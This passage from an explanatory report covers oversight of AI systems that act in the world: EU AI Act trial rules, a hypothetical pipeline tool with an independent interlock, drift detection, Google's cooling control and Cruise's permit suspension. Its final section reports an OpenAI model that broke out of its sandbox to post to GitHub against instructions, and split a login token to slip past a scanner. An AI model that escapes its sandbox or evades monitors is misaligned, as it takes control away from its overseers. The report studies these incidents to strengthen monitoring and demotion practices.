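Article 9 obliges the *provider*, usually the developer, to test such a system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The provider chooses the thresholds. Real-world testing is optional, and Article 60 sets conditions for it:

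- The provider submits a plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider may normally go ahead.
- The people who take part give informed consent, with an exception for some police uses, and can withdraw at any time. Control-room staff would presumably count as participants, but people who live beside the pipe would not.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.
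- The test lasts at most six months, which the provider can extend by another six.

The requirement that outputs be reversible suits a silent trial or advisory mode, but it would be hard to meet if the tool closed valves itself. The time limit protects participants from an indefinite experiment, but it also limits the evidence. At ten leaks a month, the company would see 120 leaks in a year. Even if the tool missed none of them, the company could claim only that its miss rate is below 2.5%.

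Article 14 deals with human oversight in ordinary use. The provider has to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. It also sets no rate at which people must catch errors, so a company could install a stop button and train its staff without testing whether they notice a planted error.

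The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft are covered by their own legislation, but EASA describes its first proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the Act will affect aviation through EASA's rules.

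### The five regimes compared

| Regime | Trials before use | Main evidence | Numerical threshold | Who decides | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial guidance | Test equipment, then hardware in the loop | Test results and logs | None for safety | The operator | No |
| EASA's AI proposals | No fixed sequence | AI assurance and human factors | Existing aircraft limits | Aviation authorities | Not yet |
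| FDA | Depends on the device | Analytical and clinical validation | Case by case | The FDA | The law, but not the guidance |
| UN driving rules | Simulation, track and road | Safety case and monitoring | None for overall safety | An approval authority or assessor | Under the 1958 agreement, once in force |
| EU AI Act | Testing, with real-world trials optional | Risk management and documentation | The provider sets it | For infrastructure, usually the provider | Yes, from the new dates |

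All five regimes require an organisation to define the system's intended use, test it under the conditions of that use and monitor it in service. They also increasingly rely on the organisation's own argument that the system is safe. According to a UN session report quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, the draft driving rules put more weight on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release. None of the five requires a silent trial followed by a period in advisory mode, so a company that skips advisory mode may still comply.

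The industrial guidance and the driving rules differ most over the role of people. The guidance keeps a person involved in important control actions, whereas the driving rules allow cars to operate without a driver. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, a remote operator may request a safe stop, or approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes when it is stationary, but may not drive the car. This works for cars because most can stop safely at the roadside, but it would not suit a pipeline.

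### Arguments for and against fixed numbers

A company that sets its own threshold has an incentive to choose one its product will pass. Under the industrial guidance, one pipeline company could test for two weeks and another for two years, and both could call their testing sufficient. If a regulator set the threshold, outsiders could check the results and compare companies, and managers under pressure to launch could not quietly lower it.

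A fixed number can also be impossible to demonstrate. If the regulator required a miss rate below 1%, the pipeline company would need a 30-month trial, but a company with one leak a year would need three centuries. The regulator could let small companies pool their results, but evidence from one company's pipes may not apply to another's. Companies might also meet the number by relying on assumptions that nobody can test, as they would probably have to if the limit were one death in ten million hours.

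The right number also varies with the use. A needless closure on a rural section with a parallel line is a nuisance, while one on the only line to a hospital could be dangerous. Whether a system meets any given number also depends on how people define what they are counting. The second version of Epic's model would meet a minimum AUROC of 0.90 for sepsis warnings under one official definition of sepsis but not under the other two.

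These objections are convincing for rates of rare harm, but much less so for limits on physical behaviour. Testers can repeat a cut-in many times in a day, and every manufacturer faces the same physics. A pipeline regulator could likewise limit the pressure that a closure may cause, or the time that staff may take to regain control. Passing such tests does not show that a system can handle untested situations, so the driving rules also require a safety case.

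For rarer harms, it seems better to require each company to submit its threshold, the number of cases and its reasons to an independent reviewer before the trial begins. Article 9 of the AI Act already requires providers to set thresholds in advance. But the provider of an AI system for a gas pipeline would normally assess its own compliance, so a weak threshold might go unchallenged until a pipe burst or an authority inspected the system.

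## Limited authority, monitoring and demotion

Suppose an independent reviewer accepts the pipeline company's case for a three-month trial at one valve, and later for all twelve. The tool may still perform differently in live use than it did in the trials. The company should therefore limit the damage the tool can do if it performs badly, and decide beforehand what would make it withdraw the tool's authority.

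### Limits on the first grant

Starting with one valve limits the damage a mistake can do, but it also limits what the company can learn. A single section has about one leak a year, so there is a 78% chance that it will have none in three months. The company should therefore order at least one planned closure during the trial, with a crew on site, so that the tool doesn't close a live valve for the first time in an emergency.

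The limits in the safety case still apply, so the system may close only one valve at a time, and only where a parallel line keeps customers supplied, which makes a closure fairly easy to reverse. The company adds a cap of one closing command a day so that a faulty update cannot shut valve after valve. The drawback is that if two sections leak on the same day, staff have to close the second valve themselves.

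An independent safety layer enforces the limits. Here it is the interlock, a small separate controller that reads the position of the parallel line's valves directly and blocks any command that breaks a rule. It should not share the tool's sensors, power supply or software, and the tool must not be able to change the interlock's rules. A simple design helps because engineers can test all 256 combinations of eight on-off conditions. The interlock can only prevent actions, so if it wrongly blocks a closure during a real leak, the leak continues. Every blocked command should therefore also set off an alarm in the control room.

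If the tool stops responding or its readings are more than ten seconds old, the interlock stops accepting its commands. Control returns automatically to the staff and the old leak detector, which the company has kept running. Only a person can then restore the tool's authority, because if this were automatic, a loose connection could pass control back and forth several times a minute.

### The first month with twelve valves

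In an invented but typical first month, the twelve sections produce 200 harmless events and one leak. Four days matter most:

- *Day 4.* A pump starts and one sensor indicates a leak. The second sensor disagrees, so the tool alerts the control room and sends no command. This happens four times during the month.
- *Day 11.* Both sensors indicate a leak and the tool sends a closing command. The interlock blocks it because contractors have shut the parallel line, a change that had not yet reached the tool's own records. A crew finds no leak. The contractors' work had disturbed both sensors.
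- *Day 19.* A weld cracks. The tool closes the valve within two minutes, flow past it stops, and the pressure settles. Staff reopen the valve after the repair.
- *Day 26.* The data link fails for 40 seconds at night and control returns to the staff. A supervisor restores the tool's authority the next morning.

The month ends without a needless closure, which is only weak evidence that the tool meets its limit of two a year. Even if the true rate were 12 a year, about 37% of months would pass without one. The needless command blocked on day 11 is more informative, because at two a year the chance of seeing one in any given month would be only 15%. One such command does not disprove the company's claim, but it reveals a hazard that the silent trial missed. The company can respond by requiring contractors to switch off the tool's authority before they shut the parallel line. This changes a procedure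 and not the software, so the earlier results for the tool still apply.

### Data-centre cooling at Google

Google provides the best-known example of a move from advice to direct control in an industrial plant. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that Google built with its AI laboratory DeepMind. Neural networks trained on past sensor data predicted a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could reject recommendations likely to push the data centre past its operating limits. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out.

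Evans and Gao report a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in overhead, which is all the energy that does not go to the computers. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, the overhead cut would save about 1.6% of total electricity.

In 2018 Google announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that operators had found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. That was a good reason to want direct control, but not evidence that it would be safe.

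Google's AI system has eight safeguards. It estimates its uncertainty and discards actions in which it has low confidence. It checks the remaining actions against limits set by the operators, and the local control system then checks them again. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant contact, and monitoring software looks for breaches of the limits. After a breach, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. Local rules remain as a backup, and operators can override the system at any time. Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings.

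Later, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related system in two commercial buildings. The published savings are:

| Setting | Who acted | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centre, 2016 | Operators | 40% of cooling energy | Periods with the recommendations switched off |
| Google data centres, start of direct control | The system | 12% of energy per unit of cooling | Performance before AI control |
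| The same, about nine months later | The system | About 30% | Performance before AI control |
| University campus | The system | 9% of the cooling plant's energy | A conventional controller on alternate days |
| Mixed-use building | The system | 13% | A conventional controller on alternate days |

The first three rows do not show whether promotion raised or lowered the savings, because the measures and baselines differ. The drop from 40% to 12% is consistent with the narrower operating range, but the sites may also have differed. Evans and Gao illustrate their result with a graph of one "typical day". Comparing with past performance, as in 2018, can also mean attributing the effects of new equipment or a cool year to the AI.

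The safety record is even harder to check. Gamble and Gao write that the system operates safely, but they name no sites and do not report how many overrides, rejected actions, switches to the neutral state or breaches of temperature limits there were. Outsiders therefore know which safeguards existed but cannot tell how often they were needed.

It is unclear what kind of controller Google used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning (learning from the results of one's own actions) without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues, who worked mainly at DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's, which is useful evidence about Google's controller but not a full description of it.

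The tests in the two buildings were better designed. Each lasted three months, and control alternated daily between the AI and the conventional controller. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and demand. Trane had also tuned the conventional controller beforehand, which made it a stronger baseline. The AI kept within the comfort limits about as often as the conventional controller did. But both tests took place in mild seasons, and savings were smaller when heat and demand were high, so the average savings may not hold for a whole year.

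Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be of little use to operators in predicting results at their own sites. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, but does not say how much of that efficiency comes from AI control.

### Signs that arrive before the outcomes

The twelve valve sections have about twelve leaks a year, and crew reports can take a month. If the tool's miss rate rose from 5% to 20%, the company would see only about two extra missed leaks a year, so it also needs earlier signs that the tool is getting worse.

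One such sign is a rise in overrides, because staff who cancel more of the tool's actions may have noticed a problem that no test covers. A fall in overrides is ambiguous, as it is in advisory mode, because staff may have stopped checking. Blocked actions are often a more reliable sign because they do not depend on anyone's attention. The company can also count unfamiliar inputs, such as flow readings outside the range in the silent trial or combinations of readings that the tool has never received. A change like the shift towards prostate scans in Zurich would show up in the inputs before anyone knew the outcomes.

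The company needs to agree beforehand how it will respond to each sign. Hospitals seem to be weak at this. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 reviews of clinical AI. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after release, but standards for when to act and what to do were poorly developed, and evidence from systems in routine care was sparse. Some of the reviews probably drew on the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 25 independent findings would be.

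### A running-sum test for drift

A slow change is easy to miss when each week looks almost normal. A running sum, known to statisticians as a CUSUM, adds up small excesses:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of warning signs in week *t*, and *k* is an allowance set between the normal number and a worrying one. The sum starts at zero, rises in weeks when $x_t$ is above *k*, and falls when $x_t$ is below *k*, though it never goes negative. The test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, *h*.

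On the twelve sections, the two-sensor rule normally holds back about one false alarm a week. If three a week would be worrying, the company can set *k* at 2. Eight weeks might look like this:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms held back, $x_t$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| $x_t - k$ | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Running sum, $S_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

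With *h* at 4, the test raises an alarm in week 8. With *h* at 2, it would do so in week 6, but a lower limit also produces more false alarms. If the weekly counts vary randomly around their average (following a Poisson distribution), the average waiting times are:

| Limit, *h* | Weeks until a false alarm when nothing has changed | Weeks to detect a rise to two a week | Weeks to detect a rise to three a week |
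|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 152 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | About 1,900 | 20 | 5.4 |

A limit of 4 looks attractive for a large change, since the company waits only two weeks longer than with a limit of 2 and almost never has a false alarm. But for a smaller change, it waits more than ten weeks longer. If the company ran 20 separate tests with a limit of 2, together they would raise a false alarm about every eight weeks, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

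One solution is to use two limits. When the running sum exceeds 2, an engineer investigates, which costs little. When it exceeds 4, the tool loses its authority until someone explains the rise. The company should act immediately after a single serious event, such as a needless closure, whatever the sum.

This test also detects only increases in alarms. A tool with a stuck sensor may raise none, and the company would need about five silent weeks before chance became an unlikely explanation, because a working tool that averages one false alarm a week has a 0.7% chance of staying silent that long. Feeding the tool a simulated leak every day, with the closing command disconnected, would reveal the fault much sooner.

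### Changes that make earlier evidence invalid

Some changes are deliberate, and the company can decide which tests to repeat before it makes them:

| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | What the company repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, new prompt or changed memory | Accuracy, stress tests and red teaming | All of these, including the silent trial |
| Replaced or recalibrated flow meter | Accuracy on that section, and the normal levels used for monitoring | Fault tests on the rig and a silent trial on that section |
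| New tool or permission, such as reopening valves | The hazard list, red teaming and the estimate of possible harm | The whole safety case, since this is a promotion |
| New site | Accuracy, surge measurements and the check on customers' supply | A silent trial and measurements at the new valve |
| Fewer or less experienced staff | The catch rate for planted errors and the takeover rehearsal | Advisory-mode tests and the rehearsal, but no silent trial |

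A new version must return to a silent trial if the change could make it answer the same event differently. For a change that should affect only the screen layout, the company can replay old events through both versions. If they agree on 3,600 events, the company can claim with 95% confidence that they would differ on fewer than one in 1,200 similar ones. This replay test isn't enough for a retrained model, because the two versions might differ mainly on rare leaks. The old version can usually keep its authority while the new one runs silently beside it. If the company is replacing the old version because it was unsafe, staff should take over instead.

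Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensors drifted and that their readings jumped when technicians recalibrated them. Because the AI had learned to correct for some of the error, a more accurate sensor could temporarily make the AI's decisions worse. The software that passed the AI's commands to the equipment also changed several times during the trial.

The cooling system retrained itself every day, so no version ran long enough for a silent trial. The savings are therefore evidence more about the training method and the limits around it than about any single version. Daily retraining may be acceptable for cooling an office, where an unsuitable setting usually causes discomfort or wastes energy, but a tool that closes pipeline valves should not change between tested releases.

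A language-model agent can change even when its underlying model does not. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, therefore treats the model, prompt, memory, tools and connecting logic as one configuration. An agent may propose changes to itself, but it must not control the test used to decide whether they are adopted. Each proposed version is frozen, tested on fresh cases and then given a limited release. The automatic grader is also rechecked for every version, because a new style of answer may score higher without being better. Lonkar supports the proposal with mathematics and a simulation, not a trial with a real agent.

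### What a rollback cannot undo

Lonkar notes that a rollback restores the configuration, but that some actions outside it cannot be reversed. Reinstalling the previous software will not repair a pipe joint cracked by a fast valve closure, or undo an interruption to a customer's supply.

The old version also has to start from the state the new one left behind. In the payment-service example from Zhao and colleagues, withdrawing the faulty release removes the cause, but recovery is complete only once the service and the queues of delayed work are back to normal. On the pipeline, the old version might misclassify the pressure on either side of a closed valve as a sign of a leak.

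The company therefore needs a recovery plan for each action as well as a backup of the software. If the tool wrongly closed a valve, staff would phone the operators at either end of the line, inspect the joints and reopen the valve slowly. Engineers would mark the affected records so that nobody trains the next version on disturbances the tool caused.

### Cruise loses its driverless permits

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was demoted twice in 2023. In August, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, injuring the car's passenger. According to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023), the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) limited the company to 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night while it investigated. Another state agency had voted the week before to let Cruise expand. The limit reduced the number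 of possible accidents but left each car's authority unchanged.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs an accident on 2 October in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked too late, ran over her and stopped. It mistook the accident for a side impact and, about a twentieth of a second later, set off again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped because her body made a wheel slip, and might otherwise have continued for 100 feet.

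Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a safe, stable stop away from traffic. But a fallback is also an action, and it can do harm if the system has misunderstood the situation. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission to move again. A comparable mistake on the pipeline would be to close a valve automatically, as a precaution, whenever the tool loses its data, because every broken connection would then cause a shutdown.

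The order from California DMV (2023) says that at a meeting on 3 October, Cruise showed officials video that ended with the first stop and did not mention the dragging. The officials learned of it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise later published a law firm's findings that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the 3 October meetings with officials.

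On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The crash had happened under the service permit, but the DMV reasoned that cars on the testing permit might behave the same way. According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspension had no fixed length, and Cruise could still test with a safety driver. This moved the cars down to a level at which a person could intervene.

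OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise then paused its driverless service in all markets and its chief executive resigned. Cruise had kept its driverless permits for 22 days after the crash, and for half of that time the DMV had not seen the full video. A regulator that depends on a company's account can demote a system only as fast as the company discloses the system's failures. The pipeline company's reviewer should therefore receive the interlock's log directly.

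### OpenAI pauses and restores a long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI demoted one of its own systems before releasing it to the public. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the system, a model that can work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal message service, but results for the public project it was working on were supposed to go on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to keep it from outside systems, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. Each step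 could look harmless to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions. The monitor can stop a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited internal access and reported on 20 July that several weeks had passed without a serious circumvention.

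The pause did not undo the upload's effects. OpenAI quickly withdrew the upload, but other participants in the project had already copied the method, and six later records cite it.

Returning the model to limited, monitored use was sensible, but the published evidence is thin. OpenAI does not report how many situations it replayed, what share of bad actions the monitor caught or how often it stopped harmless work. The replay also used incidents that had inspired the safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how well they handle new kinds of failure. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. Severity ratings should reflect what an action could have done, because otherwise harm avoided by luck will count in the system's favour.

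The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often. OpenAI aims to do this without weakening the safeguards, but a monitor that interrupts less often can also miss more misconduct, just as a higher *h* delays the detection of drift. To find out whether the new settings miss more, OpenAI would need to run the old and new settings on the same sessions, including some with planted violations.
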